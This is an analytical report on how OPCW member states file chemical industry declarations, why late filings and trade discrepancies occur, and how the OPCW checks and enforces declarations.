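Somalia had neither an implementing law nor a National Authority when it made its initial declaration. The declaration was due on 28 July 2013, and the Secretariat received it on 3 February 2015, just over 18 months late. The OPCW attributed the submission to a staff initiative focused on the few initial declarations still outstanding. In July 2025 Somalia was still the only member without a National Authority, and it had dropped an earlier draft law to start drafting again. It does not appear on the Secretariat's lists of states that sent annual declarations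 for 2014, 2024 or 2025.

One official, with some encouragement, can complete an initial declaration that consists only of "No" answers, but an annual declaration of trade or production requires someone to ask companies for figures every year. Somalia may have had no plants or trade to declare, so its filing is weak evidence that a government can do without the office.

Kiribati, by contrast, has a full set of laws on record, and last sent the Secretariat information about them in 2010. Its initial declaration was still missing in May 2015, more than 14 years after it was due. Gambia, Niger and Timor-Leste had no National Authority in 2021. Each has since set one up, but none of them sent a declaration for 2024 or met the deadline for 2025, possibly because they had nothing to declare.

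A state may be able to file declarations without an implementing law. Kenya and Libya had no such law on record in July 2025, yet both declared other chemical production facilities for 2024 on time, and Kenya did so again for 2025. The two governments may have used powers under other laws, such as those on business licensing, or relied on companies to reply voluntarily. The filing dates do not show whether the declarations were complete.

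### How far a missing law predicts a missing declaration

Comparing the OPCW's list of laws with the OPCW's list of declarations for 2024 tests the explanation on all 193 members.

| Laws in July 2025 | States | Sent a declaration for 2024 | Declared activities | Of these, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 130 | 86 (66%) | 77 | 15 |
| Partial | 36 | 13 (36%) | 11 | 6 |
| None on record | 27 | 2 (7%) | 2 | 0 |

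The second column includes nil declarations. Of the 63 states without full laws, 48 (76 per cent) sent nothing, compared with 34 per cent of those with full laws. This difference is weaker evidence for the legal explanation than it appears, because a country with no chemical industry has little reason to pass the law and often has nothing to declare. Tuvalu, for example, has no implementing law and sent no declaration, but it would probably have sent none even with a full law.

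A fairer test is to look at states known to have had something to declare. Three such states declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024. Syria has no implementing law, but Malta and Kazakhstan have full laws, and Kazakhstan is the most likely of the three to owe a declaration.

Late declarations provide a larger sample. Of the 13 states that declared activities without full laws, six (46 per cent) were late, compared with 15 of the 77 with full laws (19 per cent). But states with plants for scheduled chemicals tend to be more punctual, and nearly all of them have full laws. The gap narrows when only similar states are compared.

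| States compared | Late, with full laws | Late, without full laws |
|---|---|---|
| All that declared activities | 15 of 77 (19%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Those with no scheduled plants | 10 of 31 (32%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Those declaring national totals alone | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Kuwait is the missing state in the second row. If its doubtful entry for a Schedule 2 plant is a mistake, the figure on the right becomes 6 of 13. Either way, the groups are too small for a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points to mean much.

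States with full laws seem to have shorter delays. Among the late filers for 2024, the median delay was 16 days for states with full laws and about two months for the rest. Ten of the 15 states with full laws filed within a month of the deadline, but none of the six without them did. This may be because an authority with legal powers can press the last few companies for their data, while one without them has to wait. But poorer countries are more likely to lack both the laws and the staff, and six states are too few to separate the effects of the two.

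The number of states with full laws rose by 23 between 2013 and 2025, but the number declaring activities did not rise. For 2013, 91 states declared activities, 71 of them on time. For 2024, 90 did, 69 of them on time. The OPCW counts twelve states that completed their laws between July 2021 and July 2025. For 2024, seven of them sent nothing; Armenia, the Maldives and Nicaragua sent nil declarations; and only Iraq and the Philippines declared activities. Both had already filed declarations in earlier years, before the OPCW recorded their laws as complete.

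The legal data are also rougher than they appear in the table. Governments assess their own laws, and when one does not reply, the Secretariat generally keeps its old entry. Some entries date from 2010 or 2011. "Full laws" also refers to the initial measures, so a state can qualify without requiring plants to report their output. A count of the states whose authorities can compel a factory to provide data might predict filings better.

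### Staff, conflict and priorities

Late and punctual filers differ much more sharply on another measure, whether they updated the OPCW on their legislation. On 17 March 2025, two weeks before the declarations for 2024 were due, the Secretariat asked all members to update their entries on legislation. Of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 81 sent an update in that round, and 14 of those (17 per cent) were late with their declarations. Nine sent no update, and seven of them were late: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ecuador, Kuwait, Myanmar, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. The other two, Bangladesh and Ukraine, declared on time.

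Three of those seven states, Azerbaijan, Tunisia and Turkmenistan, have full laws. The pattern also holds among states without scheduled plants, where six of the seven that sent no update were late, compared with nine of the other 36. The National Authority usually has a part in both the updates and the declarations. An unanswered letter about laws and a late declaration therefore probably both result from an office with too few people, or with nobody who knows what is due, rather than one causing the other.

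Some states told the OPCW that limited staff, turnover, poor record keeping and a lack of technical expertise made it hard to report on their legislation. In several countries, frequent staff changes have also delayed the legislation itself, because each new official has to learn the subject from scratch. Elections cause similar delays by bringing in new ministers. These explanations concern national legislation under Article VII, and no comparable survey covers declarations, but yearly filing depends even more on keeping the same staff. If the only person who knows which importers to contact leaves in January, the authority has until the end of March to find a successor and rebuild the list.

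Conflict does not reliably explain late or missing declarations. Ukraine declared its activities for 2024 on 28 March 2025, in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Sudan sent a nil declaration in February 2025, during its civil war. Syria declared its trade totals for 2014 four weeks early, as its civil war was entering its fifth year, but sent nothing for 2024, after its government fell in December of that year. The change of government may have disrupted reporting more than the war had, although Syria's imports may also have dropped below the threshold. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, delays have lengthened each year.

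Some rich countries may fall short because they give the work low priority. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino still have only partial laws, and the OPCW says they have difficulty prioritising the legislation. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore have full laws and capable administrations, but they have filed late for three years running. Their delays for 2024 were 16 days at most, and delays that short are more likely to come from a tight schedule or one slow company than from an inability to collect the data. Missing the deadline has few consequences for these governments, so they may see no reason to start earlier.

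## Why import and export figures go missing or disagree

More states declare national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals than anything else, and those totals are largely trade figures. According to the OPCW's list, 84 of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024 declared such totals. The importing and exporting governments usually report different figures, although these should be easy to check because one country's exports are another's imports. For 2023, the OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 per cent. That year 124 members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, and 59 traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals.

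### Where the totals come from

National Authorities report trade in Schedule 3 chemicals on the OPCW's *Form 3.1.1 Aggregate National Data* (2013). The form has boxes for the chemical's name, its CAS number (a standard chemical identifier), the partner country and the quantity in tonnes or kilograms. The authorities can take the figures from company returns, licences or customs records.

Company returns are the best source for a chemical's identity and concentration, because the firm knows what it bought. India collects these returns even from firms that trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without producing any. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority CWC require each firm to list all its import and export transactions for the year, which must add up to its declared totals.

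A national authority receives returns only from firms it knows about, and traders are harder to track than factories. A distributor may buy one container of triethanolamine this year and none the next. National rules may also exempt small traders. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes two countries that both require returns only from firms trading at least one tonne of a certain Schedule 2 chemical. The exporting country arrives at a total of 1.2 tonnes and the importing country at 2.6. Both applied the same rule, but the trade was split differently among the firms in each country, so the rule excluded different amounts. The treaty's own threshold applies to the national total rather than to each firm.

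Licences record what a company may ship, which can differ from what it actually ships. A firm licensed to export 100 tonnes might export only 60, or send the last 40 the following January. Licences also exist only where national law requires them, and a country that licenses exports of a chemical may require no permit to import it.

Customs records include firms that the National Authority has never heard of, so they are a good way to find importers. They are less reliable for quantities because customs officers classify goods by tariff code and record the weight of the product, while the treaty requires the weight of one particular chemical.

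The OPCW's guidance lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of discrepancies. A company may report litres instead of kilograms, or an official may enter kilograms as tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

### Customs codes

Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains and revises every few years. Many codes cover a group of substances. Until the end of 2016, code 2812.10 covered seven Schedule 3 chemicals: phosgene, phosphorus oxychloride, phosphorus trichloride, phosphorus pentachloride, sulfur monochloride, sulfur dichloride and thionyl chloride. It also covered related chlorides that are not on any schedule. An official reading a customs record under this code could tell that a firm had imported 50 tonnes of something in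 the group, but not whether the country had to declare it.

The 2017 edition of the Harmonized System gave separate codes to each of the seven chemicals and to hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin and thiodiglycol. Triethanolamine had shared a code with its salts, which are not on the schedules, and now has its own code, 2922.15. The 2022 edition added a code for 3-quinuclidinol, a Schedule 2 chemical.

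Some scheduled chemicals still share a customs code, such as methyldiethanolamine and ethyldiethanolamine in Schedule 3. Schedule 2 is harder to deal with because it includes whole families of phosphorus compounds. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference work on customs codes covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals, according to India's National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. A worldwide tariff for all goods cannot have a separate code for each, so most share codes with other substances, and an authority has to ask the importer or read the invoice to identify them.

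### Mixtures

A tariff code usually describes the product rather than its ingredients, so customs officers classify shampoo as shampoo whether or not it contains triethanolamine. This rarely matters, because such products are usually too dilute to need declaring. It can matter a great deal for an industrial blend, because an official who relies on the customs weight will count the whole product instead of the chemical in it.

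Two governments can also declare different figures without either making a mistake, because states may set stricter concentration limits than the treaty's. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures with more than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical and the importing country counts those with more than 30 per cent. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer declares 21. The difference of 4.8 tonnes is above the one-tonne threshold for that chemical, so the Secretariat records a discrepancy.

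Some mixtures have their own CAS number in addition to those of their ingredients. The OPCW describes an exporter that declares 58 tonnes under the mixture's number, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The importer's figures add up to 58 tonnes, but the comparison produces three discrepancies.

### Transit and free zones

For the Convention's first 11 years, its members had no agreed definition of "import" or "export" for their declarations. In December 2008 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), which define an import as the physical movement of a scheduled chemical from another state into any place under the importing state's jurisdiction or control. An export is the physical movement of a scheduled chemical out of any such place to another state. Both definitions exclude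 transit, meaning passage through a country on the way to the intended destination, even if the goods are stored in a warehouse until the next ship.

The guidelines also specify which country to name. An importing state names the country that dispatched the goods, regardless of where the producer is, and an exporting state names the intended destination. Suppose 500 tonnes go from country A to country B through a port in country C. A should declare an export to B, B should declare an import from A, and C should declare nothing. If A's records give only the port and A declares an export to C, a single cargo causes two discrepancies, because C declares no import to match A's export and A declares no export to match B's import.

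The case is harder if a trader in C buys the cargo, stores it for two months and then finds a customer in B. The stop in C was more than a change of ships, so C probably has both an import and an export to declare, and B should name C as the source. A's exporter may never learn of the resale, and C's authority may not know that the trader exists.

Chemicals shipped to a state's free ports and free trade zones, where goods can usually enter without customs duty, count as imports because these areas are under the state's jurisdiction. But according to the OPCW's guidance, the state may be unaware of these shipments and so leave them out of its declaration.

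The guidelines are voluntary and leave each state to decide how to collect its data. They can get governments to use the same definitions, but they don't help an authority find an importer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Country A declares that it exported 500 tonnes of triethanolamine to country B, and B declares 320 tonnes of imports from A. The gap of 180 tonnes is six times the 30-tonne threshold, so the Secretariat writes to both governments. Their officials eventually trace the gap to the following items.

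| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Exports to B that A declared | 500 |
| Cargo that left A in December and reached B the next January | −80 |
| Cargo that left A the previous December and reached B this January | +20 |
| Triethanolamine in a blend that only A counts | −50 |
| Purchases by a distributor that B's authority never asked | −70 |
| Imports from A that B declared | 320 |

The year-end shipments account for a net 60 tonnes. A counts goods when they leave and B counts them when they arrive, so neither government has made an error. The 80 tonnes will cause a gap in the opposite direction the following year, when B declares cargo that A has already reported. Under the OPCW's guidance, neither state has to amend its declaration, and the Secretariat deducts the amount from both years' discrepancies.

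Suppose countries A and B trade a 200-tonne blend containing 25 per cent triethanolamine. A's law counts mixtures above 10 per cent, while B uses the treaty's limit of 30 per cent, so A counts the shipment and B does not. Both are allowed to do this.

Only the distributor's 70 tonnes were wrongly omitted from a declaration. When B adds them, its imports rise to 390 tonnes. The Secretariat then deducts the net 60 tonnes for the year end, which leaves a discrepancy of 50 tonnes. This is still above the threshold, even though both declarations are now correct. A similar discrepancy can recur every year while the two countries keep different concentration limits.

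Suppose instead that B declares nothing. Its law might require reports only from firms that import at least 30 tonnes, while 15 distributors import 26 tonnes each. None of them has to report, so B's officials count zero tonnes instead of 390. If they could search customs records for code 2922.15, they would find all 15 firms in an afternoon. Without those records, they may not learn that B has anything to declare until the letter arrives from The Hague.

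### How many transfers disagree

The Secretariat records a discrepancy when the declared import and export quantities differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold. The 2022 figures below come from the OPCW (2024). The 2019 figures come from *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary of OPCW data by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

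| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

States declare only yearly totals, so a "transfer" here is presumably a year's trade in one chemical between two countries rather than a single shipment. Of all declared transfers, including the half that fall below the threshold, about 35 per cent had discrepancies in each year.

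The discrepancy rate has hardly changed. There were 25 fewer discrepancies for 2023 than for 2022, but also 28 fewer transfers above the threshold. The Stimson Center, citing data for 2017 and 2018, described the rates in earlier declarations as consistent with the rate for 2019.

There are more discrepancies than underlying problems. One cargo that crosses the year end can appear in two years' figures, a transit error can count twice, and a mixture with its own CAS number can count three times. A gap of 31 tonnes also counts the same as one of 5,000 tonnes.

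The OPCW's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not give the number of discrepancies that governments resolved. They state only that the Secretariat continued to follow up with the countries concerned. A discrepancy can also be resolved without the figures matching. In another of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and the importer declares 20. The exporter finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were triethanolamine and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so it no longer counts as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained it.

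These counts also give a rough idea of how many states owe a declaration and send nothing, which cannot be worked out from the filing lists alone. The discrepancies for 2022 involved 94 states, but only 85 states had declared activities for that year by the end of 2023. At least nine states had therefore declared no activities even though a trading partner reported an amount above the threshold. The same subtraction for 2023 (89 minus 88) gives at least one state. These are minimums because they assume that every state that declared activities also had a discrepancy. However, some of the nine may have owed nothing, if the chemical only passed through their territory or the partner named the wrong country.

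Of the 124 states involved in Schedule 3 transfers in 2023, at least 36 had not declared any activities for that year, so their names must have come from their trading partners' declarations. Many of them may have had no duty to declare because they stayed below the 30-tonne threshold.

### What has been done about it

In 2008 the Conference recommended that states adopt its guidelines as soon as practicable and asked the Secretariat to report on progress after three years. More than a decade later, the import and export figures for about seven in ten of the larger transfers still disagreed. Because the data begin in 2017, they cannot show whether the guidelines brought the rate of disagreement down from an even higher level. The new customs codes of 2017 have not visibly reduced the rate, although it might have risen without them.

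Much of the OPCW's recent work on the problem has been training, some of it with the WCO. In May 2023 the two organisations held a conference in the Congo on customs control of toxic chemicals, with 53 participants from 27 African states. The WCO also attended a similar meeting for the Pacific in Vanuatu in September 2024, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025). Tonga, which had still not filed its initial declaration, was among the 16 states there. The OPCW has also trained instructors from customs academies in Kenya and Angola to teach other officers the Convention's rules.

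Other events have been for National Authorities and companies. In October 2024, officials from 16 states met in Madrid to compare how they resolve discrepancies. Fecc, the European association of chemical distributors, held a webinar with the OPCW on discrepancies and a searchable database of scheduled chemicals (Fecc 2024). Distributors were a sensible audience because they are often the firms that authorities miss. The OPCW's accounts of its events give attendance but no later discrepancy figures for participating countries, so it is unclear whether the training has helped.

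Declarations of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. Both the sending and receiving states declared 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023 and nine of ten for 2022. Because both governments almost always have to give advance notice, each has a record of the shipment before it leaves. Schedule 1 trade is also tiny, and the states involved, such as France, Germany and the United States, tend to have experienced authorities. Advance notice might also improve the match for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, but it would take far more work, because each of the roughly 1,600 yearly transfers could consist of dozens of shipments.

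### Diversion or bookkeeping

Import and export figures disagree for 70 per cent of the larger transfers, so most of the discrepancies must have ordinary causes. Countries with good administrations have them too. All 16 states at the Madrid workshop declared their activities for 2024, and 15 did so on time. A chemical that leaves one country and never appears in another's records could still be on its way to a weapons programme. If one of the 567 discrepancies for 2023 were such a case, an investigator who picked a discrepancy at random would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it.

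The ordinary causes leave different traces, and officials can use these to narrow down the possibilities.

| Cause | Pattern in the declarations | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment across the year end | A similar gap in the opposite direction the next year | Dispatch and arrival dates |
| Transit country named by mistake | A matching gap with a third country | Final destination on the shipping documents |
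| Wrong chemical | An opposite gap for another chemical between the same two countries | Invoice and product specification |
| Wrong unit | One figure is about 1,000 times the other | The company's original return |
| Importer nobody asked | Imports lower than exports, often every year | Customs entry, then the importer's stock and sales records |
| Diversion | Imports lower than exports | False or missing delivery records, or a buyer with no plausible use for the chemical |

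The last two look the same in the declarations, and more trade statistics will not distinguish them. Someone has to find the buyer and establish what happened to the chemical, which is mainly a job for the importing country's government. Using 300 tonnes of imported triethanolamine does not make a cosmetics factory subject to routine OPCW inspection, because only production makes a plant declarable under Schedule 3.

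A government that checks its records and finds no mistake can select "not identified" as the cause on the OPCW's reply form. This answer confirms its original figure but leaves the discrepancy unexplained. A large discrepancy is more suspicious than most if both governments give this answer and the discrepancy recurs with the same chemical, especially a Schedule 2 chemical. The OPCW does not break down its annual totals by cause, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases are of this kind. In the passages on discrepancies in its last two annual reports, the OPCW does not mention diversion or any other cause.

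Diversion can occur even when import and export figures match. An importer can correctly declare all 500 tonnes and divert some of them after they arrive. If smugglers hide a shipment from both governments, there are no figures to compare, and a diversion of less than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical need not cause a discrepancy. Exports to countries outside the Convention also lack a second figure, because those countries send no declarations to the OPCW. For 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries. The United Nations notes that the Convention permits this trade for Schedule 3 chemicals but bans it for those on the other two schedules.

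## How omissions in a declaration are found

The Secretariat can compare one government's trade figures with another's, but it has no second set of figures for a factory's output. If a state leaves out a plant that sells only domestically, no other member's declaration will include the missing output, so the Secretariat has to rely on the state's earlier declarations, its answers to questions and what inspectors find on site.

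### Checking a declaration against itself

The simplest checks use only the declaration. Each chemical's name should match its CAS number, each plant site should have a location and an activity listed, and the parts of the declaration should be consistent. If the declaration lists 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol produced at a Schedule 2 site, the state's national production figure should be at least 300 tonnes.

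A mismatch is not always an error. According to the OPCW's lists, Iran declared Schedule 2 plant sites for 2023 and 2024 but has no entry for Schedule 2 national totals in either year. The three-year rule for idle sites could explain this. But Iran had forecast Schedule 2 activity for 2024, so the Secretariat had a reason to ask whether that activity took place.

Software can make such comparisons quickly if the figures arrive as data rather than on paper. The share of filers using the OPCW's secure online system rose from 34 per cent for 2022 (33 of 98, including nil declarations) to 40 per cent for 2023 (41 of 102). Staff may have to type in some of the other declarations before software can compare them.

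### Comparing it with earlier declarations

The Secretariat holds each state's previous declarations, plant by plant. The published lists give only the dates for each class of chemical, but even these show changes that warrant a question to the state. Estonia, Myanmar and Uzbekistan declared national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals for 2022 but included none in their declarations for 2024. Azerbaijan declared other chemical production facilities for 2022 but only trade for 2024. Guatemala declared trade for 2022, other chemical production facilities for 2023 and trade again for 2024.

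Estonia's imports may have fallen below the threshold, but plants are less likely to appear and disappear. Azerbaijan and Guatemala may have sent no update for their plants, which would then stay on record with their old details.

Declarations can also be compared with earlier forecasts. By the end of 2023, 38 states had forecast activity at Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites for 2024, according to the OPCW, and all 38 later declared such sites for that year. Seven more states declared sites for 2024 without having forecast any: Ireland, Kuwait, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Slovakia had sent a nil forecast.

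These seven did not necessarily break the rules, because some of the Schedule 2 sites may have been idle and the lists leave out notices of new activity during the year. Britain, by contrast, forecast Schedule 3 activity for 2024 and then declared nil for its Schedule 3 plant sites, so the Secretariat knew that Britain had not omitted the plants by mistake.

### Asking states that have stopped declaring

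Each year the Secretariat asks states that have stopped declaring whether their activities are still declarable. It contacted ten states in 2022 (OPCW, 2022), eight in 2024 and eight in 2025. In 2024, it had contacted seven of the eight by the end of May.

The OPCW's status reports don't name these states or give the number or content of their replies, but later filings provide indirect evidence for 2025. The OPCW had contacted eight states by the end of May 2025, presumably from among the nine that had stopped declaring at that point. Six of those nine later declared activities for 2024, so at least five of the eight still had something to declare. None of the nine had sent a nil declaration by the end of March 2026. The states that had stopped declaring in that round were usually late rather than no longer active.

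It is less clear whether the Secretariat's question prompted these declarations. Bahrain, Azerbaijan, Serbia, Myanmar and Indonesia all filed between 3 June and 1 August 2025, possibly in response. But Indonesia, Kuwait and Serbia had also sent nothing for 2023 by the end of May 2024, and declared their activities later. Even if the Secretariat contacted them in 2024, they did not file on time in 2025.

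The Secretariat probably also contacted the Philippines and Uzbekistan in 2024 about their missing declarations for 2023. Neither state had submitted one by the end of 2024, although both filed for 2024 on time.

This check, as the OPCW describes it, looks back only one year, so a state could drop out of the count by declaring nothing two years in a row. If Kazakhstan, Malta and Syria send nothing for 2025 either, they will no longer be states that declared activities the year before. The Secretariat may still pursue them in other ways.

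### What inspectors can check

The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024, the number the Conference had set in the budget. The figures below, except for the averages, come from the OPCW's annual report.

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector days | Average inspector days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 |
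| All | 200 | 2,223 | 11.1 |

Under the Verification Annex, inspectors have more to check at Schedule 2 sites than at Schedule 3 sites or other chemical production facilities. At a Schedule 2 site, they check that quantities match the declaration, that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a banned use. They may stay up to 96 hours. At the other sites, they have 24 hours unless the state agrees to more.

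States declare the output of other chemical production facilities only in broad ranges, so inspectors have few figures to correct. Mistakes are more likely to concern the kind of plant or whether it must be declared. Inspectors may find that a site has closed, has fallen below the threshold or only blends chemicals it buys. Such a visit corrects the record, but it takes time the inspectors could have spent at a plant that needs checking.

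The OPCW's summary of its 2024 inspections does not give the number of corrected declarations or wrongly classified plants. The number of inspections does not show how common these errors are, because it depends on the budget rather than on how many problems the Secretariat expects. If inspectors found mistakes at 20 of the 200 sites they visited, the error rate of 10 per cent would apply only to those sites. It could not be applied to plants that states had failed to declare, because inspectors choose only from declared plants.

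Most plants also wait a long time for an inspection. Suppose 4,000 other chemical production facilities were eligible and each was equally likely to be chosen. With 137 inspections a year, a given plant would have a 3.4 per cent chance of being inspected in any year and about a 30 per cent chance of being inspected at least once in ten years. An error in its declaration could easily last ten years.

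Declaring fewer plants can lower the number of inspections a state may receive. The Annex limits combined yearly inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities to three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared, with a maximum of 20. A state that declares 120 such sites can receive nine inspections a year. If it leaves out 20 of them, the limit falls to eight.

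### Correcting the declaration

Before they leave, inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the state's representatives and the plant's staff. They then write a report, to which the state can add comments. If questions remain, the Director-General must ask the state to clarify them.

One correction can affect several parts of a declaration. Suppose inspectors visit a plant that a state declared only for unlisted organic chemicals and learn that it also made 250 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical. The state must declare a Schedule 3 plant site and add the 250 tonnes to its national production. If the plant will make more than 30 tonnes the following year, the state must also include the plant in its next forecast. Because the site made more than 200 tonnes, the site also becomes eligible for Schedule 3 inspections.

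Outsiders can rarely see these corrections, because the Secretariat's lists do not mark amendments. Ecuador's entry for 2024 changed between the June 2025 and March 2026 editions, either because Ecuador had amended its declaration or because the Secretariat had corrected its own list.

Even a full count of amendments would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on both how careless a country's companies are and how thoroughly its authority checks old returns. A country that corrects no declarations may have no errors to correct, or it may not be checking for them.

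### The 2004 audit and what has changed

In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that many member states had not submitted complete and accurate declarations. Its review covered the whole Convention, including the destruction of weapons, so the finding was not about industry alone. The auditors did not inspect factories abroad to measure the error rate themselves.

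Filing has improved since then. The declarations for 2003 were due in the spring of the audit year, and more than twice as many states were late with them as with the declarations for 2023.

It is harder to tell whether the declarations have become more accurate. The OPCW's status reports for the Executive Council record when declarations arrive, but not how much they leave out. The import and export figures show no sign of improvement, though many of the discrepancies do not involve an omission. The 2004 finding may therefore not describe today's declarations, but punctual filing does not show that the problem has been solved.

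### Plants that nobody declared

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the Secretariat cannot use one to visit an undeclared factory on a separate site. Inspectors might come across an undeclared plant while visiting a declared one on the same site. But if they ask to see other parts of a Schedule 3 site or another chemical production facility to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree on the extent of access with the host government.

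A member state that suspects an omission in another's declaration can ask that state's government to clarify it. Under Article IX of the Convention, the government must answer within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt. The member can also ask the Executive Council to obtain the clarification. These procedures may uncover an honest omission, but they depend on the government to find out what the country's factories make and report it truthfully.

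Any member can also request a challenge inspection, which can cover any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The Secretariat cannot start one. The accused state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. The state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must give them access within the perimeter no later than 108 hours after they arrive, although it can protect sensitive equipment and documents. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

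No state has ever used this power, and the OPCW recorded no request in 2024. The Secretariat still trains for such inspections, and the training covers negotiating access, collecting samples and interviewing witnesses.

A challenge inspection is a drastic way to deal with an incomplete industry declaration. The requesting state has to accuse another government of a possible breach, and may have to reveal how it learned of the plant. If the inspectors find nothing, the requesting state is embarrassed. If it abused the procedure, the Council can also consider making it pay towards the inspection. The United States published its complaint about Myanmar's undeclared fertiliser plants but did not request a challenge inspection.

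Even the milder procedures can become confrontational. The Open Nuclear Network (2024), a research organisation, examined cases under the chemical and biological weapons conventions for a report on enforcing the nuclear test ban. It concluded that formal requests for clarification are very public, and that governments can build confidence more easily in private. This is a good reason to start with a private question when a plant is missing from a declaration, especially since the cause may be a forgotten form. But other members may then never learn whether the government answered.

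A dedicated OPCW team has been trying to clarify Syria's incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons. That case differs because it concerns a weapons programme rather than an overlooked factory or importer.

### Public information and software

Many undeclared plants would be easy to find in public sources. Companies advertise their products, regulators publish environmental permits, and satellite images can show whether a large plant is operating. A National Authority can compare these sources with its list of companies without waiting for an inspection.

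The main difficulty, as with Myanmar's fertiliser plants, is that public sources usually give a plant's capacity rather than its output. This matters less for a large plant. A urea plant that makes 500 tonnes a day passes the 200-tonne threshold on its first day, so evidence that it ran at all would be almost enough to show that it should have been declared. A small factory that makes several products in the same equipment is harder to assess, because it could stay below the threshold for any one scheduled chemical and a satellite image would not reveal which chemical it was making.

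Software could search far more sources than the Secretariat's staff can read. In 2024 the OPCW launched an AI Research Challenge and held a conference in Morocco on how artificial intelligence could help implement the Convention. A working group of its Scientific Advisory Board produced a report on artificial intelligence in March 2026, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's publications.

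Even accurate software would produce many false leads, because most firms have nothing undeclared. Suppose it screens 10,000 firms, 100 of which failed to declare plants they should have declared. If it flags 90 per cent of those 100 firms and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will list 585 firms, only 90 of them correctly. The Secretariat could not inspect these firms, so it would have to pass the names to governments. A National Authority with legal powers could then write to 585 firms instead of 10,000, but one without such powers would have to rely on the firms to reply voluntarily.

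## How the OPCW responds: reminders, publicity, help and formal powers

The Secretariat can send reminders, publish the dates on which states filed, and offer training and advice. It cannot fine a government that declares late or collect the missing figures itself. Stronger measures are up to the member states, which can give a government a deadline to comply and suspend its rights if it does not. They do not appear to have gone that far over an industry declaration.

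### Reminders and the 2007 decision

On 27 November 2007 the Executive Council adopted a decision on late declarations, EC-51/DEC.1, which is still the basis for most of the Secretariat's work on them. The OPCW quoted the decision's main provisions in a June 2014 report. The Council asked every state to file on time and set a deadline of 30 March 2008 for two groups that were not filing. The first was states that had reported no activities in their initial declarations but had since found some, and the second was states that had initially reported activities but then sent no annual declarations. The Council asked both groups to say by the same date whether they wanted help. It also asked any state that expected to be late to tell the Secretariat "at the earliest possible date".

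None of these requests carries a penalty. In January 2013, Eswatini (then Swaziland) was the only state the OPCW still placed in the second group. It was still there in June 2014, more than six years after the Council's date. The OPCW recorded no further step against it in either report. Eswatini is also absent from the OPCW's lists of states that declared for 2024 or met the deadline for 2025, although it may no longer have anything to declare.

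Early each year the Secretariat sends all members a diplomatic note with the decision's requirements and the coming deadline. In 2025 it sent the note on 16 January, 74 days before declarations were due, according to the OPCW. It has sometimes sent a second note in September, as in 2012 and, according to the OPCW, in 2017. It sent the second note of 2012 six days before the first forecasts were due. That is too late to help an official who still has to ask companies for the figures, though it can help one who has them and forgot to send them.

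### Publicity

The Secretariat's published lists of annual declarations put little pressure on states that send nothing, because those states do not appear on them. Failures to file an initial declaration are easier to publicise because every member owes one. In January 2013 the OPCW named the nine states that had not filed theirs and gave the date each had been due, including Kiribati's, which was 12 years overdue.

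Other governments sometimes add to the publicity. In its compliance report for 2014, the United States named seven states without initial declarations and concluded that the Secretariat could not carry out its verification tasks for them. In the previous year's report, it argued that members "should be held to their obligations", including the detailed rules on declarations. Both accounts rely on copies of the reports on Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes.

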